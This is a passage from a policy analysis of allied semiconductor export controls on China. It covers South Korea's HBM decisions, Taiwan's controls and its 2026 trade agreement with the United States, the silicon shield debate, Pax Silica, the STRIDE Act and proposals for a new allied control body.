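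HBM matters more to China's AI industry than the plants in Xi'an or Dalian do. The research group Epoch AI calls it the key bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips and does not expect Chinese suppliers to close the gap with Nvidia by 2030. During their 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls. If Washington had agreed, it would have traded away a restriction on mainly South Korean goods without South Korea taking part in the talks.

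### What Seoul controls itself

In August 2024, South Korea amended its law to allow export controls agreed by smaller groups of countries. The following month its trade minister, Cheong Inkyo, said that "economic security requires more than unilateral action". But by March 2025 the government had not used this power to control exports of HBM or the machines that stack it.

South Korea specialises in the stacking machines, called thermal compression bonders, which use heat and pressure to join the layers of a memory stack. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the advanced models made by Hanmi, a South Korean company, were restricted. They did not say under whose law, but it was more likely American, since BIS had extended its jurisdiction over South Korean equipment in December 2024. They doubt that the restriction matters much, because CXMT stockpiled tools and can run older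 bonders more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT could also still buy Japanese machines for making the vertical connections through a stack.

Seoul is stricter about technology that its own companies could lose to competitors. Its list of "national core technologies" had 76 entries by March 2025, and the legislature had strengthened the law behind the list in January 2023 and December 2024. In September 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees accused of trying to steal trade secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese chipmaker. These measures keep some chip technology from China, but their purpose is to protect South Korea's commercial lead, and they did not stop Samsung from selling China millions of finished HBM stacks.

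The government has responded differently to American requests depending on the target. It stayed out of the sanctions on Russia in 2014 but adopted export controls on Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Washington at first left South Korea off the list of countries exempt from its new Foreign Direct Product Rules for Russia, then added it within days, once Seoul agreed to adopt matching controls.

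The December 2024 rules offered a similar exchange for chipmaking equipment bound for China, but South Korea had not accepted it more than three months later. US officials had reportedly been asking for such controls since early 2024. Seoul did not reject cooperation outright, and it joined Pax Silica in December 2025. Allen and Goldston attribute South Korea's hesitation over the controls to its export-based economy and fear of Chinese retaliation. China was its largest chip market and home to three of its companies' most important plants, whereas Russia was a small market that could do it limited economic harm.

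Seoul has even less to gain from restricting HBM exports itself. The country exemption in the December 2024 rules covers equipment, so listing HBM would probably not give South Korea the final say over its own exports. American law already stops most of the sales, so South Korea already gets whatever safety comes from a weaker Chinese AI industry. S, F and L therefore drop out of the earlier inequality, and Seoul should match only if P + M is greater than R, meaning that the better protection and payment it expects would together outweigh the extra Chinese retaliation.

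American rules continue to affect South Korean companies without such a decision. The November 2026 rule on remote access also narrowed a fast track that chipmakers used for orders from designers in other countries, to stop Chinese buyers from hiding behind shell companies. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported fears that this would hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and South Korean packaging firms. American controls have caused resentment in South Korea for years. Lee and Strub (2024), in *U.S.-ROK Tech Cooperation*, found that South Korean policymakers considered the effects of the controls disproportionate and an obstacle to closer cooperation on technology.

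### The 1987 memorandum

South Korea agreed to American-backed export controls in 1987, when it signed a memorandum with the United States on protecting strategic goods and technical data. The memorandum committed South Korea, which was not a member of CoCom, to withholding the goods on CoCom's lists from communist countries. South Korea added export controls to its Foreign Trade Act the same year, according to *Historical background export control development*, a chronology of export control law.

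Washington wanted to stop communist countries from buying in South Korea what CoCom members refused to sell them. American protection looked firm, with about 40,000 US troops in the country, and South Korea also had its own reasons to agree. The Soviet Union and China backed North Korea, and Seoul had no diplomatic relations with either. American law at the time let Washington offer countries outside CoCom easier access to American technology if they adopted comparable controls. Congress was also threatening that year to ban imports from Toshiba, and South Korean electronics companies depended on the American market too.

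South Korea gave up little trade when it signed the memorandum, because its trade with communist countries was only beginning to open up two years later. By then, the state trade agency KOTRA (1989) had published a report on strategic goods and "northern trade", with one chapter on the memorandum and another on how to respond to the controls. In China, by contrast, South Korean companies had already built plants and won customers before Washington asked for controls.

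Under the 1987 memorandum, South Korea wrote the controls into its own law and licensed its own exporters. Since December 2024, by contrast, its companies have had to seek US permission to export HBM made in South Korea to China. The firm US security guarantee in 1987 may have helped produce the memorandum, but South Korea stood to lose so little trade and had so many other reasons to sign that the guarantee's effect is unclear.

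### What China did over THAAD

South Korea's fear of Chinese retaliation comes partly from experience. In July 2016 it agreed to host THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, to defend against North Korea. China objected that the system's radar could scan Chinese territory.

The South Korean retailer Lotte gave up a golf course for the site in February 2017. Chinese authorities then closed most of its roughly 110 supermarkets in China, mainly citing fire safety, and Lotte eventually sold the business. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million in 2016 to about 4 million in 2017. Chinese broadcasters also dropped South Korean entertainment. Beijing never formally acknowledged most of these measures, which made them hard to challenge.

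Washington did little to offset the losses. In April 2017, while China was still applying pressure, Trump said South Korea should pay $1 billion for the missile system. That October, Seoul eased the dispute by saying it was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile defence network, and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance.

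China punished South Korea for hosting THAAD, an American missile defence system, and the United States then asked South Korea for more money. A South Korean official who remembers this could reasonably expect little American help if China retaliated over chip controls. However, Chinese pressure did not make Seoul give up THAAD, which it considered necessary for its defence.

China also spared memory chips in 2017 because its electronics factories needed them. That protection has since weakened. Beijing restricted purchases from Micron in 2023, and YMTC and CXMT can replace more foreign memory than they could in 2017. The plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian are also easier to target than exports, because Chinese inspectors can close them as they closed Lotte's shops.

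### Did Washington link chip controls to protection?

The United States has bargained with South Korea over trade and defence together. A joint fact sheet in November 2025 combined $350 billion of South Korean investment and a 15 percent American tariff with American support for South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. The United States also promised that tariffs on South Korean chips would be no higher than those on chips from a comparable competitor.

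The timing of the chip licences does not clearly link them to that bargain. BIS announced the withdrawal of VEU status in August 2025, four days after Trump hosted President Lee Jae-myung in Washington and just after South Korean companies had promised large investments. The annual licences came about six weeks after the fact sheet. They could have been a reward, but BIS had already said in August that it intended to license the plants' existing operations, so they can be explained without a further concession.

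The clearest known bargain over chip licences involved Solidigm and a factory. The Korea Times account of those talks does not mention troops, submarines or the 2025 trade deal. Any link between the licences and American protection is therefore unproven, though officials could have made one privately.

The companies' search for Chinese equipment is also poor evidence that they had lost faith in American protection. Reports of the search appeared on 5 August 2026, eleven days before Trump ordered cuts to the joint military exercises. The companies' stated concern was future American limits on exports and repairs, which would give them reason to seek alternatives even if the US security guarantee were secure.

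If Seoul did come to trust Washington less, changing South Korean law would not free its companies from American law, but it has more influence over enforcement. American officials need South Korean records and investigators to trace HBM that passes through distributors such as CoAsia, and Patel and colleagues consider South Korean cooperation essential to stopping that trade. A resentful government could keep its controls in place but investigate fewer cases, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the cause was resentment or a shortage of staff.

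## Taiwan: dependence on the United States without a defence treaty

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its own territory. It also has the weakest American security guarantee of the four suppliers. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, while Taiwan has a 1979 US law that promises weapons but leaves open whether US forces would fight. Taiwan has still promised in writing to align its export controls with the American ones, though that agreement was not in force in late November 2026. If doubt about US protection made governments less willing to match these controls, Taiwan should be the most reluctant of the four.

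### What the Taiwan Relations Act promises

The United States and the Republic of China, as Taiwan's government calls itself, signed a defence treaty in December 1954. Each declared that it would act against an armed attack on the other's territory in the western Pacific. On 15 December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would recognise the government in Beijing and end the treaty. The treaty required a year's notice, so it ended at the start of 1980.

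Many members of Congress thought Carter's plans left Taiwan too exposed. They passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which he signed on 10 April 1979. It deals with defence in several ways:

- **Weapons.** The United States will supply the arms Taiwan needs for a "sufficient self-defense capability". The president and Congress judge what that requires.
- **Force and coercion.** The act calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, a matter of "grave concern". It also makes it American policy to keep the capacity to resist such coercion.
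- **Response to a threat.** The president must promptly tell Congress about a danger to Taiwan, and together they decide on "appropriate action".

The Taiwan Relations Act does not oblige the United States to use the capacity it maintains to resist coercion against Taiwan. Treaty allies also depend on a president's judgement, but they have a declaration that the United States will act. The act is broader than a typical defence treaty in one respect, because it mentions embargoes. This matters for chips because China could cut off Taiwan's exports with a blockade, without firing on the island.

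The act also gave the two governments a way to make agreements without diplomatic relations. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a private non-profit corporation, represents the United States, and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) represents Taiwan. Their agreements have full force under US law, according to a regulatory notice republished by Justia (2013).

### After the treaty ended

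Taiwan kept its distance from Beijing despite losing the treaty. In 1979 its president, Chiang Ching-kuo, answered Chinese overtures with a policy of no contact, no negotiation and no compromise. Taiwan went on buying American weapons. In 1982 the United States refused to sell it a more advanced fighter and told Beijing that it intended to reduce arms sales gradually. Taiwan then developed its own fighter, but American companies helped to design the aircraft and its engine.

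Taiwan also continued research that could have led to a nuclear weapon. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of the programme, Washington made Taiwan shut it down. Taiwan's defence treaty with the United States had ended eight years earlier, but it complied because it still needed American arms and the American market. This differs from Gerzhoy's account of West Germany, which gave up nuclear weapons for fear of losing American protection.

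Taiwan's chip industry grew out of the same dependence on the United States. Taiwan licensed its first chipmaking technology from the American company RCA in 1976, and TSMC, founded in 1987, built its business largely on orders from American chip designers.

Taiwan therefore depended more on American policy after the treaty ended, as Snyder's account of abandonment would predict. But it had few alternatives, because it had no other protector and its rulers had fought a civil war against the Chinese communists. Trade with China did grow from the late 1980s, when Taiwan began to let its residents visit the mainland, but cheap labour and political reform at home explain that better than the end of the treaty years earlier. The comparison also provides little evidence about export controls themselves, since Taiwan never belonged to CoCom.

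### What Taiwan controls

Taiwan licenses exports of "strategic high-tech commodities" under Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act. China is a restricted destination, but the restriction on exports to China covers only 12 categories of wafer-making equipment. It excludes integrated circuits and important wafer materials and carries no matching criminal penalty, according to the public broadcaster PTS's *立院公聽會討論修貿易法* (2026). In July 2026 Chung Chia-pin, a governing-party legislator, complained that more than 10,000 items were controlled for other restricted destinations. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, promised to review the 12 categories, according to the Central News Agency's *立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中* (2026).

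In June 2025 Taiwan added 601 companies, organisations and people, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of restricted buyers, bringing the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). By June 2026 the total had passed 11,480, according to Taiwan's International Trade Administration (2026). Taiwanese companies need a permit to sell to anyone on the list. The government says the list is based mainly on those of the UN Security Council and friendly countries.

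Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC brought it closer to American policy but had little effect on trade. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and other Taiwanese technology companies had also pulled back before the listing, as TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reported. The listing may matter more for smaller suppliers of parts, materials and construction work, which American officials find harder to monitor.

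Taiwan is strictest about the technology for making chips. In 2002, two decades before the American rules of October 2022, it began letting its chipmakers build factories in China, but only with older processes. A 2022 amendment to its National Security Act made it a crime to steal "national core key technologies" for a foreign power, punishable by up to 12 years in prison. The government's list includes processes for making chips at 14 nanometres and below.

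These limits also apply to friendly countries. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and they later charged the Taiwanese subsidiary of Japan's Tokyo Electron, where one of them had worked. In late 2025 officials described another limit, known as "N-2", under which TSMC's factories abroad should use processes at least two generations behind its newest one in Taiwan. TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres in Taiwan late that year, so its factories abroad should use the 5-nanometre family or older. That family includes the 4-nanometre chips that its Arizona plant makes.

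The limits on technology serve Taiwan's own interests by protecting a commercial lead, keeping the best factories at home and denying China knowledge it could use against Taiwan. The United States also wants to deny China that knowledge, but it has been working against Taiwan's aim of keeping the best factories at home.

### Enforcement after TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Enforcement was weak enough that TSMC chips reached Huawei through Xiamen Sophgo. After the discovery in October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having a business relationship with Huawei. CSIS later reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the processing chips, or dies, used in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two of these dies, so the supply was enough for about a million 910Cs before manufacturing losses.

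The United States led the response. In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC to stop making AI chips at 7 nanometres and below for Chinese customers. In January 2025 it told chip factories to presume that the most advanced processors they make for others are controlled, unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for them. In April Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of more than $1 billion. Taiwan added Huawei to its export control list in June, but that would not have covered an order from Sophgo.

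In June 2026, American senators urged the administration to stop TSMC and other contract chipmakers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). The senators considered this a remaining loophole in US export controls.

Diversion from Taiwan now also involves finished servers. Prosecutors in Keelung have charged eight people over the illegal shipment of Super Micro AI servers to China, PTS reported. Exporting AI chips to China without authorisation is not a crime in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times article *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), so prosecutors presumably have to rely on other offences, such as false declarations.

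In June 2026 Taiwanese officials were considering controls on AI chip sales to every customer in China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Such controls would cover intermediaries like Sophgo without officials first having to identify the real buyer. But The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that leaders in Taipei had expressed discomfort at restricting the industry that made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world.

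The legislature held a hearing on the problem on 2 November 2026. Legislators have proposed a new Article 13-2 of the Foreign Trade Act, which would control certain chips, materials, parts and equipment, raise penalties, confiscate illegal profits and ban shipments routed through third countries to evade the rules. According to PTS, Lin Chin-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, thought the ministry could instead publish a longer list for China under its existing powers. That would be quicker and easier to update, but it would not by itself create the missing criminal penalty.

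### What Article 5.2 requires

Taiwan has also promised such changes to Washington in the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which AIT and TECRO reached in February 2026. Article 5.2 covers export controls. Under paragraph 3, which concerns semiconductors and related technology, Taiwan "shall align its export control rules" with American ones, "particularly with respect to the U.S. Foreign Direct Product Rule" (FDPR). Some accounts say that the article obliges Taiwan to build the FDPR into its own law, but the wording is less exact than that.

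| Paragraph of Article 5.2 | What Taiwan must do | Taiwan's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Align with US controls in force and ensure that nobody undermines them or "backfills", meaning supplies what they withhold | Narrow controls on goods for China |
| 2 | Add measures against diversion of advanced chips, chip equipment, machine tools and computing items to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Ministry studying them |
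| 3 | Align with US rules, particularly the FDPR | Ministry planning to do so |
| 4 | Enforce controls through administrative and criminal cases | Unauthorised AI chip exports to China not a crime |
| 5 | Start legal reforms for national security controls on unlisted goods, beyond weapons of mass destruction, and for controls on intangible technology | Reforms needed |
| 6 | Consult the US "with a view to restricting" dealings with companies on American lists | Own list, drawn partly from allied ones |

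"Align" could mean several things. Taiwan could require its own licence for every chip that the American rule covers. It could make it an offence to export a chip without the American licence, which would leave the decision to Washington. Or it could write its own version of the rule and claim authority over goods that other countries make with Taiwanese technology. The agreement does not specify which, and it sets no deadline for aligning, although it gives Taiwan fixed periods for accepting American medical devices and changing its labour laws.

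Paragraph 1 has received less attention than paragraph 3 but may have a broader effect, because it covers American export controls in general. Washington can change those controls without Taiwan's consent. If it loosens a rule, as it did for Nvidia's H200, a Taiwanese rule copied from the older version would be stricter than the American one.

Paragraph 6 is weaker because it requires Taiwan to consult on restricting the companies on the US Entity List, but not to copy the list. A Taiwanese researcher made a similar distinction in August 2026, suggesting that Taiwan review the companies Washington had listed before 2022 without automatically adopting every American designation (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*, 2026).

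### What Taiwan received

The agreement lowered the American tariff on most Taiwanese goods from 20 percent plus the ordinary tariff to a total of 15 percent, or the ordinary tariff if that was higher. For a machine part with an ordinary tariff of 4 percent, the total would fall from 24 percent to 15 percent. The agreement also exempted more than 2,000 products from the additional tariff, according to the WTO Center's *US, Taiwan finalise deal to cut tariffs, boost purchases of US goods*.

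In a separate memorandum on chips in January 2026, the United States promised Taiwan preferential treatment in any tariffs that followed its semiconductor investigation, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade, Investment* (2026). The trade agreement also provides for Taiwan to buy $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment from 2025 to 2029.

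The agreement gave Taiwan very little on defence. The United States agreed to "streamline and enhance defense trade", which could speed up weapons deliveries, while Taiwan resolved to spend more than 3 percent of its GDP on defence. The agreement contains no promise to defend Taiwan. Under it, Washington will only consider Taiwan's security cooperation when granting trade preferences, and may consider it when administering export controls. Equivalent Taiwanese controls on chipmaking equipment could free Taiwan's exporters from the American rule of December 2024, but the agreement does not guarantee that.

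In the agreement's written terms, Taiwan exchanged export controls and investment for tariff relief. In the earlier inequality, this mainly offers Taiwan economic rewards (M) and a way to avoid economic penalties (F). Taiwan may still hope to gain protection (P), since refusing a protector's request is risky even when nobody mentions defence.

Even that relief is uncertain, because the agreement lets the United States impose further tariffs for economic or national security reasons, and either side can withdraw with six months' notice. A US Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 also removed the legal basis of the tariffs the agreement was meant to reduce. The administration then opened investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act to replace those tariffs, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026).

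Most of the Taiwanese goods concerned have faced a total tariff of 10 percent since the first of these investigations ended in July, below the rate in the agreement. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed 15 percent for Taiwan, or 25 percent if talks proved unsatisfactory. Public hearings begin on 25 January 2027. These rates affect only about a fifth of Taiwan's exports to the United States, because chips and electronics make up over 70 percent and the new US chip tariffs have not yet appeared.

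The agreement was not in force. It takes effect the day after both sides have given notice that their domestic procedures are complete, and Taiwan's government had not yet sent it to the legislature. Vice-premier Cheng Li-chiun said on 26 November that the government would submit it once the American process had confirmed the 15 percent rate (謝, *美車何時進口零關稅*, 2026). Opposition parties hold a majority in the legislature. Scholars cited in Liberty Times' *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅* (2026) warned that rejection could bring higher tariffs, since Section 301 sets no upper limit.

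Taiwan has begun to carry out some of the terms anyway. In July it set up a mechanism to block imports made with forced labour, partly to meet its trade commitments, according to *Taiwan launches mechanism to block imports tied to forced labor* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that in November the economics ministry was planning to align Taiwanese rules with the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Taiwan's chip controls could therefore tighten before the agreement takes effect, or even if it never does.

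### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese hope that their chip industry protects them in a way no American promise can. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" for this around 2000. The idea is that China will not attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States will help because it needs them too.

China has good economic reasons to avoid a war that would stop Taiwanese production. For years it has spent more on imported chips than on imported oil. It could not simply seize the factories and run them, because they depend on foreign machines, parts, software and engineers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable.

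However, China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and its leaders may accept heavy economic losses to pursue it. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and has held repeated large exercises there since 2022, when Taiwan's lead in advanced chips was near its height. Neither led to an invasion, but this could be because Taiwan's chip industry deterred China or because China was not ready to attack for other reasons.

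American export controls also weaken this half of the shield. The less China can buy from TSMC, the less it would lose by stopping TSMC's production. China would still lose a great deal, because it provides roughly a tenth of the company's revenue and its electronics factories use many Taiwanese chips that the controls do not cover. But each new restriction that Taiwan adopts sends more business to China's own chipmakers and slightly reduces Beijing's reason for restraint.

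The evidence that chips affect American attitudes is stronger, and includes the Reagan Foundation's survey. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 attributes Taiwan's importance partly to its dominance in chips, but more to its position between Northeast and Southeast Asia. History supports that ranking. The United States signed the 1954 treaty before Taiwan had a chip industry, and sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island in 1996, when buyers could still find comparable chips elsewhere.

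Taiwan's chip production also gives the United States a stronger reason to prevent an attack than to send forces once one has begun. Chip factories need steady electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel by sea, so a war would probably stop production whether or not the United States intervened.

### Does moving production abroad weaken it?

The United States also has a reason to stop depending on Taiwan for chips. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted the country to make half of the chips it needs. He argued that it would be hard to protect Taiwan while relying on it for almost all of them, because the United States would need chips to fight. Cheng Li-chiun said Taiwan would not agree to such a split. The $250 billion commitment followed in January.

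Critics in Taiwan worry that a United States with its own advanced factories would have less to lose if China took the island. Lutnick's argument partly answers this worry, because a country that can keep making weapons and computers during a war may be more willing to risk one. But it assumes that Washington has reasons other than chips to defend Taiwan. If chips are the main reason, making them at home would reduce its incentive to defend the island, as the critics fear.

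Chip production is moving to the United States too slowly to end American dependence on Taiwan soon. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would be in Arizona once its planned factories there were complete. If TSMC then still made 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, Taiwan's share would be 0.90 × 0.70, or 63 percent. Losing that supply would still be a disaster for American technology companies, though the United States could keep its most urgent military and AI projects supplied. The N-2 limit keeps the newest processes in Taiwan for longer, and most of TSMC's research remains there.

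American support has not visibly fallen as TSMC's investment has grown. TSMC raised its planned spending in Arizona to $165 billion in March 2025, and the administration announced a record arms package for Taiwan that December. This is weak evidence in either direction, because most of the planned factories had not yet been built. The investment may also earn goodwill from a president who has accused Taiwan of taking America's chip business.

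### Could Taiwan withhold cooperation?

Taiwan could in theory use its chips to demand firmer protection, most drastically by threatening to stop supplying American companies. It has little experience of such threats. In September 2025 it announced that 47 kinds of chip product would need approval before export to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of Pretoria, but it suspended the measure two days later. Withholding chips from American companies would cut off Taiwan's largest customers, damage the reputation for reliability that TSMC's business depends on, and strengthen the American case for moving factories.

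Taiwan could more plausibly refuse to tighten controls on China. But American law already covers most of the advanced chips made in Taiwan, and TSMC cannot run its factories without American tools and software, so refusing would recover few sales. It would also help China obtain better processors for the forces that threaten Taiwan. S, the safety gained from a weaker Chinese AI industry, is therefore probably larger for Taiwan than for any of the other three suppliers. Chinese retaliation would harm Taiwan, but Beijing already puts military and economic pressure on it for other reasons.

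Enforcement gives Taiwan more leverage, as it does South Korea, because American officials need local help to find diverted servers and disguised orders. Taipei could also delay its criminal penalties without openly refusing to cooperate. But Washington might respond with heavier penalties on TSMC, or Huawei might find another intermediary like Sophgo in the meantime.

The government will not submit the trade agreement until Washington confirms the tariff rate. This suggests that Taiwan can bargain over economic terms, although it is still preparing stricter export controls in the meantime. It would be much harder for Taiwan to obtain a firmer defence commitment by threatening to withhold those controls. The United States has kept its intentions ambiguous since 1979, partly to avoid encouraging either side to start a conflict, and a president could not easily give up that ambiguity in exchange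 for a licensing rule. If the threat failed, Taiwan would have shown the country it most needs that its cooperation was conditional.

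## Pax Silica and proposals for a new allied control body

If the United States will not offer its chip suppliers stronger protection, it needs another way to keep them cooperating on export controls. Since December 2025 it has been building Pax Silica, a group that coordinates AI and chip supply chains, and American lawmakers and researchers have proposed firmer arrangements. An ally that doubts American protection will judge each arrangement by what it would gain from joining even if US forces never came to its aid.

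### What Pax Silica's members have promised

The US State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington. Its founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, mostly states shared beliefs. The signatories "encourage" joint projects in fields such as chips, energy and minerals, and "intend" to strengthen their cooperation. The declaration creates no committee and sets no deadlines or penalties for members that do nothing. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, describes the text as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new chip policies.

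The declaration does not mention export controls. In the closest passage, members accept that they should coordinate how they enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies. Each member keeps its own policies, so the Netherlands could honour this passage without changing any licensing decisions. The declaration also contains no promise of military help. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some observers saw Pax Silica as a "club" that could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors.

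Even this wording may be negotiable. The original text contains the phrases "coercive dependencies" and "state-backed overcapacity". When India signed, eNewsTime's *AI Dominance Push* quoted a version with "excessive dependencies" and "overcapacity" instead, which sound less like accusations against China.

### The Dutch and Taiwanese positions

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed Pax Silica at its launch. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). A separate statement on AI had 35 signatories. It commits governments to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

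The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica without signing, as Particle News' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* reported. The trade journalist van Gerven (2025), in *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains*, and Elcano both counted the country as a member from the start, but its foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, did not sign until June 2026, in Washington, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026). The government hoped membership would help the country keep its leading role in chips. The EU joined the same week, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced.

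Sjoerdsma used the same trip to lobby against the MATCH Act. "If cooperation becomes cooperation by force, that's undesirable", he said, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) pointed out that signing Pax Silica did not commit the Netherlands to any payments or settle that dispute.

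Taiwan attended the launch as a guest and has not signed the declaration. In a joint statement with the United States on 27 January 2026, it agreed to "endorse the principles" of the declaration and to work closely with the signatories. Focus Taiwan noted that the statement did not specify whether Taiwan would sign. The State Department lists Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant", according to BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*. Van Gerven presumes that Taiwan is not a full member because China claims the island.

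### Pax Silica's first year

Ten governments signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. It comes closer to export controls because it defines what members should protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that "sensitive technologies" include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage. EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory would fit that definition. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

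Governments that agree on a definition could later turn it into a control list. But according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like duties, and any measures depend on later national decisions.

| | Founding declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
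| South Korea | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| Netherlands | Signed June 2026 | Did not sign |
| Taiwan | Endorsed the principles, January 2026 | Did not sign |

The group now defining sensitive technology therefore lacks the Netherlands, the only country that sells EUV machines, and Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in San Francisco even though they were not among the original seven, so joining Pax Silica late does not explain the Dutch absence.

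In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. A cargo verification system, starting in Panama, was to receive up to $50 million, but as of mid-November the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, also cited a manufacturing course with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026).

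An ally that doubted American protection would still have reason to join, because membership requires almost nothing of it and Elcano expects the United States to put its partners ahead of ordinary customers if supplies run short. However, China may hold membership against a country. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". Because joining requires so little, the Dutch signature is only weak evidence that The Hague still trusts Washington.

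### The STRIDE bill

U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the *STRIDE Act* in November 2025. It would require the State Department to seek common export controls with countries that have significant chip industries. The bill seeks most of the concessions to Washington that the four suppliers have not yet made. These include controls on servicing chipmaking machines, which matter most to the Netherlands, on photoresists, where Japan dominates, and on the bonding machines that South Korea makes for stacking memory. Participating countries would also share intelligence and stop their companies from supplying what another participant withholds.

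As introduced, the bill also sets out what happens if talks fail. The State Department would regularly assess whether each country's measures were "sufficient to fully prevent" the transfer of chip technology to countries of concern. If they were not, it would explain the deficiencies and request a meeting of the Export Advisory Review Board, a cabinet-level body that settles disputes between departments over licences. The board would have 21 days to decide on a plan. The State Department would give the board recommendations for applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule to that country's products, and name companies or research institutes there for the Entity List.

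No country could meet that standard if officials read it literally. The United States itself would fail, because TSMC's chips reached Huawei despite American controls. In practice, the wording would give the State Department wide discretion over which allies to find inadequate.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the STRIDE Act and advanced it on 22 April 2026 (AIP, *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act of 2025*) by a vote of 44 to 0 (LegiList, *STRIDE Act*). FDD Action (2026), the advocacy affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, had promoted the bill the day before.

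The bill would require American officials to negotiate, which would benefit an ally whether or not it trusted the US security guarantee. The original text offers allies little else. It provides no money or tariff relief, and it mentions "trusted supplier networks" only as an aim.

### A small group for chipmaking equipment

Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a "CoCom 2.0" to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would first control exports of chipmaking equipment, then extend the controls to the rest of the chip supply chain. Six governments whose countries all make something essential to that supply chain should find it easier to agree than Wassenaar's 42 members, and Russia would have no veto. Because the group would be informal, it could include Taiwan, which is not a Wassenaar member.

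The article recommends that members harmonise their lists and licensing policies but does not propose a voting rule. That rule would matter a great deal if, for example, ASML applied to sell an immersion machine to a Chinese maker of car chips.

- If the group agreed only on a list, the Dutch government would decide, as it does now.
- If the group copied the original CoCom, the application would go to the other five members, and any of them could block it.

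The second rule would also bind the United States. If the group's list were later extended to AI processors, the Netherlands or Taiwan could block sales like those of Nvidia's H200 to China. That would answer the allies' complaint that Washington sells what it asks them to withhold, but this administration seems very unlikely to give five other governments a veto over American exports. Limiting the list to equipment at first would avoid that obstacle but leave the complaint unanswered.

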